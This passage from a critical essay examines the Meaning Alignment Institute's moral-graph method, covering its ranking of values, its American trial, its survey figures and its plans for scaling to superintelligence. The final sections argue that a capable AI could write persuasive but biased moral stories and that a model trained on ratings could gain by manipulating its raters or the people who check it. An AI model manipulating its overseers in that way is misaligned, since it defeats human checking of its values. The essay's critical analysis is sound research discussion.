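The Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier post, *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (2023), gives the fullest argument for ranking in this way. In its example, Alice thinks Betty's value is more comprehensive than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. The post argues that by preferring Betty's value, Alice has endorsed Betty's judgement in this area of morality, so it's reasonable to count her as a supporter of Carla's value too. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a unique job. They argue that a worldwide vote would produce a mediocre choice, whereas asking everyone to refer the best person they know, and following the referrals, might find someone exceptional.

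If the people who chose B would gladly move to A, and those who chose A would gladly move to D, then counting each value's supporters separately ignores what they have said about each other's values. A count would also favour whatever most people think of first.

But Alice endorsed a value, and Betty may hold a good value without being a good judge of other people's values. The argument also fits the original plan better than the trial. In the plan, participants compared other values with their own, so Betty would know at least one of the two values from experience. In the trial, participants judged stories about values similar to theirs, and the people who voted for the step from A to D may never have lived by A.

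Even along a single chain, D may not be wiser than B when D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B. Someone may no longer need B because A does its job. If D then replaces A by balancing it with other concerns, part of what B protected may be lost, and the person may need B again. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume some transitivity. Based on participants' survey answers, they say it seems to hold for at least one step, but that it needs more research. Such evidence would support ranking D above B, but it wouldn't help compare D with F, since no chain connects them.

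In its post, the Meaning Alignment Institute describes the choice as a trade-off between legitimacy and wisdom. Counting only direct votes would be the most legitimate option, while following the chains further might find wiser values that fewer people had chosen for themselves. The institute proposes an adjustable setting for how far to climb this "wisdom gradient". It says transitive votes seem fairest where the graph has no loops, because people then roughly agree on which values are wiser.

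### What happened to "Informed Autonomy"

In the trial, Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether the process brings expertise to the top of the ranking without anyone naming the experts in advance. For the abortion question, they used relevant life experience as a stand-in for expertise. A language model searched the interviews for participants who said they had had an abortion or considered one. It found 60 such conversations, which had produced 20 distinct values. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in about 13 of the conversations (22%).

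They then tracked this value's rank as they added edges from more participants. It rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when they ranked values by direct votes.

The result shows that PageRank can rank a value higher than a simple count would, which is the kind of case we would expect from the referral argument. But it is a single value, chosen because it was the most common in the group. The other 19 values accounted for 78% of the conversations, and without knowing where they ranked, we can't tell whether PageRank favours experienced people or just favoured this card. One traced example can't support the claim in the paper's abstract that expert values "often" rise to the top.

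The measure of expertise is also rough. The search might have counted the participant behind "Religious Adherence" as an expert because of the pregnancy scare at college. People with experience of a decision know things that others don't, but they don't all arrive at the same value, since there were 20 values in these 60 conversations.

### Loops and unresolved conflicts

Klingefjord and colleagues expect most conflicts between values to disappear before the ranking. Some turn out to be conflicts between slogans, some arise because two values belong to different contexts, and others end when both sides accept a balancing value. They leave the remaining conflicts, about 4%, out of the graph. The graph then gives no guidance on choosing between the two values, so the model has to use its discretion. This fits Taylor's view that reason may be unable to settle some disputes.

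Judgements can also form a loop. If people judge B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C, no value is at the top. The trial produced one small loop, and the researchers ignored its edges when they computed the ranking. Finding only one is encouraging, but the test was mild because the edges were spread over three scenarios and several contexts, and only edges in the same context can contradict one another.

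Klingefjord and colleagues expect loops to appear where a question is really about power, so that one side can win only if the other loses. They admit that their process cannot answer such questions, and suggest separate personalised models or another method, such as voting. Loops can also arise without a power struggle, when consistent rankings are combined. For example, three equal groups of voters might rank three values from wisest to least wise as follows: honesty, tact, loyalty for the first group; tact, loyalty, honesty for the second; and loyalty, honesty, tact for the third. Two of the three groups then put honesty above tact, two put tact above loyalty, and two put loyalty above honesty.

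Power struggles can also leave no loop in the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute says in its post that the process should resist misuse by "the numerous against minorities", and it expects such cases to be detectable in the data. But if a large group consistently judges its own value wiser than a small group's, a majority rule produces an ordinary edge. The stricter 2023 rule would prevent this only if enough of the dozen or so people who happened to judge that story belonged to the minority.

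## Whether the judgements show gains in understanding

Most readers of a transition story may well be right that its narrator became wiser, but Taylor's reasoning applies only if the narrator also corrected an error. Most of the evidence on whether readers' votes reflect such corrections comes from the American trial.

### What participants thought of the process

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited the 500 participants through Prolific, a research recruitment service, and matched the sample to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% said they felt well represented, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. People whose first answers had sounded ideological were about as satisfied with their cards as everyone else.

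For comparison, the researchers ran two groups of 300 people on Pol.is, a platform where participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. One group repeated the Collective Constitutional AI exercise and proposed rules for a chatbot. The other discussed how ChatGPT should answer the girl considering an abortion, starting from 25 replies taken from the main trial. MGE scored higher on every question the researchers considered relevant.

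People evidently liked the process, but we can't tell why from this comparison. The Pol.is groups had no interview, values cards or stories, and a patient interviewer alone might raise satisfaction. We would learn more about the edges from a control group that kept the interview and the cards but voted without stories. Even then, people can enjoy a process and learn from it but still misjudge which of two values is wiser.

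The Meaning Alignment Institute searched the data for cases in which a Republican and a Democrat had supported different values but both judged a third value wiser than either, and it reports finding many. Such cases should be rare if people were just voting for their own side. However, both voters had read stories by the same language model, and the stories may have produced some of the agreement.

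In another test, Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants cards from the scenario they had chosen and from other scenarios, and asked which would be wise to apply in the chosen one. Participants picked 38.2% of the cards they saw from that scenario and 38.3% of those from the others. The researchers conclude that the values generalise. But they had argued against averaging values because context matters a great deal, and a card that suits a question about abortion and a question about homework equally well may just be vague. The software also chose popular or recent cards that resembled the participant's own value, which probably excluded cards that would have seemed out of place.

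### Would people also have accepted the reverse story?

On Taylor's account, a step is a gain only if nobody can tell an equally plausible story in the other direction. Klingefjord and colleagues explain that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each step look like a gain. They report no test in which participants read a story about the same two values with the direction reversed.

A reversed story for the parenting example is easy to write. A mother encourages her son's every enthusiasm. He takes up astronomy, chess and the guitar, and drops each one when it gets difficult. She comes to see that she wanted achievement for him all along, and that curiosity doesn't lead to it without discipline. This story has the same structure as the published one and appeals to the same shared good.

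Researchers could give each version to a random half of the participants. Suppose 80% accept the move from discipline to curiosity. If only 20% accept the reverse, participants are responding to the values. If 75% accept it, they are mostly responding to the storytelling, and the edge's direction depends on which value the model started from.

The institute's 2023 report provides some reassurance, since readers seldom disagreed about direction. The institute calls the two edges that failed for this reason "bidirectional", which might mean that readers disagreed about a single story or that the model had written stories in both directions for those pairs. In either case, most readers probably saw an argument for only one direction, so their agreement is weak evidence of a gain in understanding.

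Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the stories are susceptible to model bias and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway participants. Bias could enter at almost any stage, because language models also conducted the interviews, wrote the cards, merged them and chose which ones to compare. The published edges seem to lean one way. They rank curiosity above discipline, engaging with one's confusion above following one's intuition, and thinking critically about different perspectives above receiving a list of them.

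Many Americans may sincerely prefer reflection and exploration, but a chatbot may also tell better stories about these values than about others. Reversed stories would help to separate the two explanations, as would stories about the same pairs by human writers or a different model.

### One figure with two meanings

Klingefjord and colleagues report a survey result of 89% twice and describe it differently each time. According to the main text, participants saw their own value alongside two neighbours in the finished graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. According to an appendix, 89% of people with a "less wise value" said they endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. The appendix refers readers back to the main text, so both passages probably describe the same question.

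Taylor's condition is that the person who held the old view accepts the correction. A participant may accept that most people preferred another card without coming to prefer it, just as a candidate who loses an election can agree that the count was fair and still think the winner's policies are wrong. Only endorsing the other card would come close to meeting Taylor's condition, and even that isn't quite enough, because the participant also has to recognise what they had confused or overlooked.

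The people who answered the fairness question may also have included some who had nothing to concede. Someone whose value ranked at the top did not have to accept any other value as wiser, and is likely to find that ranking fair.

Other summaries of the result support the fairness reading. Klingefjord and colleagues write in their abstract that 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair even if their own value had not won. Edelman and colleagues (2025) write that 89% found both the process and the output fair.

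The difference matters because Klingefjord and colleagues use the endorsement reading in three arguments. They cite the survey when they say wisdom judgements seem to be transitive for at least one step. They use the figure to argue that winning values reduce the influence of ideology. They rely on people having "retroactively endorsed" wiser values when they suggest that humans could check the moral reasoning of a more capable AI. If participants said only that their value's position was fair, the survey doesn't support any of these arguments. A better question would be whether participants would now choose by the other value and, if so, what they had been missing.

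### Judging someone else's change

The participants read about a fictional person's change of values and didn't go through one themselves. Klingefjord and colleagues were encouraged that people could evaluate moral reasoning they had not lived through.

Taylor leaves room for outsiders, such as the friend who helps Joe, but Joe can then compare the friend's suggestion with what he feels. Edelman gives a similar example in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, a podcast interview about the 2025 paper. Somebody who is bad at hiring might welcome a mentor with a better sense of what makes a good employee, whereas nobody who likes vanilla wants to be taught a wiser taste. The person hiring can try the mentor's approach on real candidates and see how the new employees turn out. By contrast, the participants had only a short story and a multiple-choice question.

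Klingefjord and colleagues say values cards are hard to fake because people learn what a value involves paying attention to only by living by it regularly. If so, a reader who has never lived by either of two values is badly placed to compare them. Choosing stories that resemble the participant's own value only partly solves this problem. In a stronger test, volunteers would try the supposedly wiser value for a few weeks and then say whether they still needed the old one.

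### Did the process clarify "Religious Adherence" or replace it?

Klingefjord and colleagues use the interview behind "Religious Adherence" to show how the graph can move people beyond ideology. They say participants widely endorsed the winning value in that branch, "Faith-anchored personal growth", as wiser. Under this value, ChatGPT would consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience.

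There is some reason to see this as a clarification, since the participant spoke of having matured in their faith, and the winning card keeps faith while adding growth. But the participant also said that the Bible offers guidance for almost any circumstance, and never mentioned conscience. For a believer who thinks scripture should correct the conscience, a card centred on conscience leaves out the main point. Klingefjord and colleagues do not report whether this participant accepted the winning card.

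The participant also told a real transition story in the interview. Looking back on the pregnancy scare at college, they said they had been mostly concerned about themselves. They had since changed their mind about being pro-choice, and now thought about how others would feel. This is closer to Taylor's examples than the story about astronomy, because the participant named something they had neglected. It also runs from personal judgement towards scripture, roughly the opposite direction to the edge. The procedure left this transition out of the card it produced from the interview.

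A participant's sincere story about a change doesn't prove that the change was a gain. Someone who left a strict church could tell an equally sincere story about learning to trust their conscience. Taylor's argument requires comparing the two stories, but the graph contains only a judgement about one direction of change.

The measure of ideology doesn't show whether people gained understanding either. Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model rate how ideological people's first answers were, and it treated "strong normative judgments about the lives of others" as one sign of ideology. A person who sincerely believes that abortion kills a child can hardly state that belief without making such a judgment. Someone who moves from scripture to personal conscience may therefore sound less ideological whether or not the move corrects a mistake.

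Later descriptions make the change sound smoother than it is in the transcript. Edelman and colleagues write that people who wanted a biblical answer turned out, on reflection, to care about the girl's "personal relationship with faith and conscience". That phrase is much closer to the winning card than to anything the participant said. In the podcast, Edelman says that people who start with "abortion is murder" are telling a very different story within minutes. The participant did move from a slogan to a personal history, but their view of other faiths did not soften.

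### Using people's own stories

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that real transition stories from users' conversations might replace the generated ones. The person telling the story would have lived by both values, and could answer questions about what changed and whether they ever missed the old value. The model would no longer have to generate a reason for the transition.

Real stories have their own bias, because people who have changed their minds usually think they were wrong before. Converts and people who have lost their faith both describe their change as seeing more clearly. Researchers would need to look for stories of change in both directions and show them together, so that readers could compare the errors each person claims to have corrected. They would also need many more participants, since few people will have moved between any two given values among the 85.

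If both directions turn out to be equally convincing, there should be no edge between the two values. The graph would then have fewer edges, but those left would have passed a test that hasn't been applied to the present ones.

### Plans for a larger graph

In 2023, the institute planned to follow the trial with a graph covering 100 cases instead of three, with participants from around the world. It estimated that participants and computing would cost $50,000. It would then train a version of ChatGPT on the graph and test whether people preferred that version. In the 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were already training a model on a new, larger graph and would soon know whether users liked the model.

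The project seems to have moved from human judgements to synthetic ones. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord promised an open model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months, with crowd workers evaluating the model. The short final report on the grant says other funders had covered the project, and gives no results. *Research Applications*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's undated list of projects, describes the work in progress as a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" for training an open model.

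The Meaning Alignment Institute released a model, *WiseLLama-8B*, in 2024. According to its model card, developers trained it on artificial conversations about harmful, heavy or exploratory questions. They used a chain of prompts to work out what deserved attention in each situation, and trained the model to label passages of its replies with the considerations behind them. The card mentions no moral graph, "wiser than" votes or comparison by users, and it says there is no accompanying paper. The model may give thoughtful answers, but these would not show whether the edges from the American trial improve a model's behaviour.

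A trial in another country would be especially useful, because Taylor thought that moral argument may fail between cultures that share too little, and a sample of Americans can't show how often this would happen. People elsewhere might well judge discipline wiser than curiosity. Klingefjord and colleagues say it is not yet known how the process would work in places such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. In 2025, Edelman and colleagues still use the American trial as their example, and they list as an open question whether MGE can cover larger and more diverse populations.

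Edelman and colleagues keep the idea behind the edges. They propose that an AI system could recognise a value partly by whether it is a demonstrable improvement on another from the perspective of the person who holds it or of the moral community. They describe the general approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

They also warn that users may be satisfied with how an AI has represented their wishes because it has subtly manipulated them. They direct this warning at systems that store values as plain text, where a long conversation makes it hard to separate what users wanted from what the model suggested. But MGE also depends on a conversation with a model, and "Religious Adherence" contains words that the participant never used. Although a structured card can exclude slogans, it can't show whether its contents came from the person or the model.

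### Could people check edges that an AI proposes?

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that the moral graph can scale to superintelligence. A highly capable AI would propose new values and edges, and humans would check the reasoning, perhaps with help from weaker AI systems that they can evaluate. The AI could then develop its morality in steps that people can inspect.

The researchers argue that the trial already shows people can assess claimed gains in wisdom. But a good assessor must reject bad reasoning as well as accept good reasoning, and the researchers did not include deliberately flawed stories to test whether participants would notice the flaws. GPT-4 wrote every story the participants read, and a more capable model would presumably write more persuasive ones.

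The institute saw this problem in 2023 and set three conditions. An AI must not be able to invent good-sounding moral reasoning for arbitrary transitions, humans must still be able to check the reasoning, and a long series of sound steps must not lead to a biased or bizarre graph. Klingefjord and colleagues repeat the hope in 2024 without these conditions. Reversed stories would test the first condition directly. If a model can persuade people to move from discipline to curiosity and also the other way, their approval is a weak safeguard.

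Even a small rate of mistakes adds up over a long chain. If people judge each step correctly 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they judge all 20 steps of a chain correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Later steps might repair earlier mistakes, but a persuasive model with a consistent bias would tend to repeat them.

Training could make this worse. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values cards are less prone to over-optimisation, where a model pursues a measure so hard that the measure stops serving its purpose. Their reasons are that the cards are closer to what people care about and apply only in certain contexts. But the format can't prevent the problem by itself. A model trained to earn high ratings for following a card still benefits from manipulating its raters, and one trained to propose edges that people accept would benefit from manipulating the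 people who check them.

Some edges should be easier to check than others. An AI might propose that a doctor who always tells patients everything at once is neglecting those who have asked not to know. Doctors can find out whether there are such patients and how they fare. If the AI says that honesty was "really about" connection, people can do little more than judge whether that sounds right. The formal definition of an edge includes the two values, the context and the person's judgement, but no field for the error being corrected. Adding one would give human checkers a specific claim to investigate.
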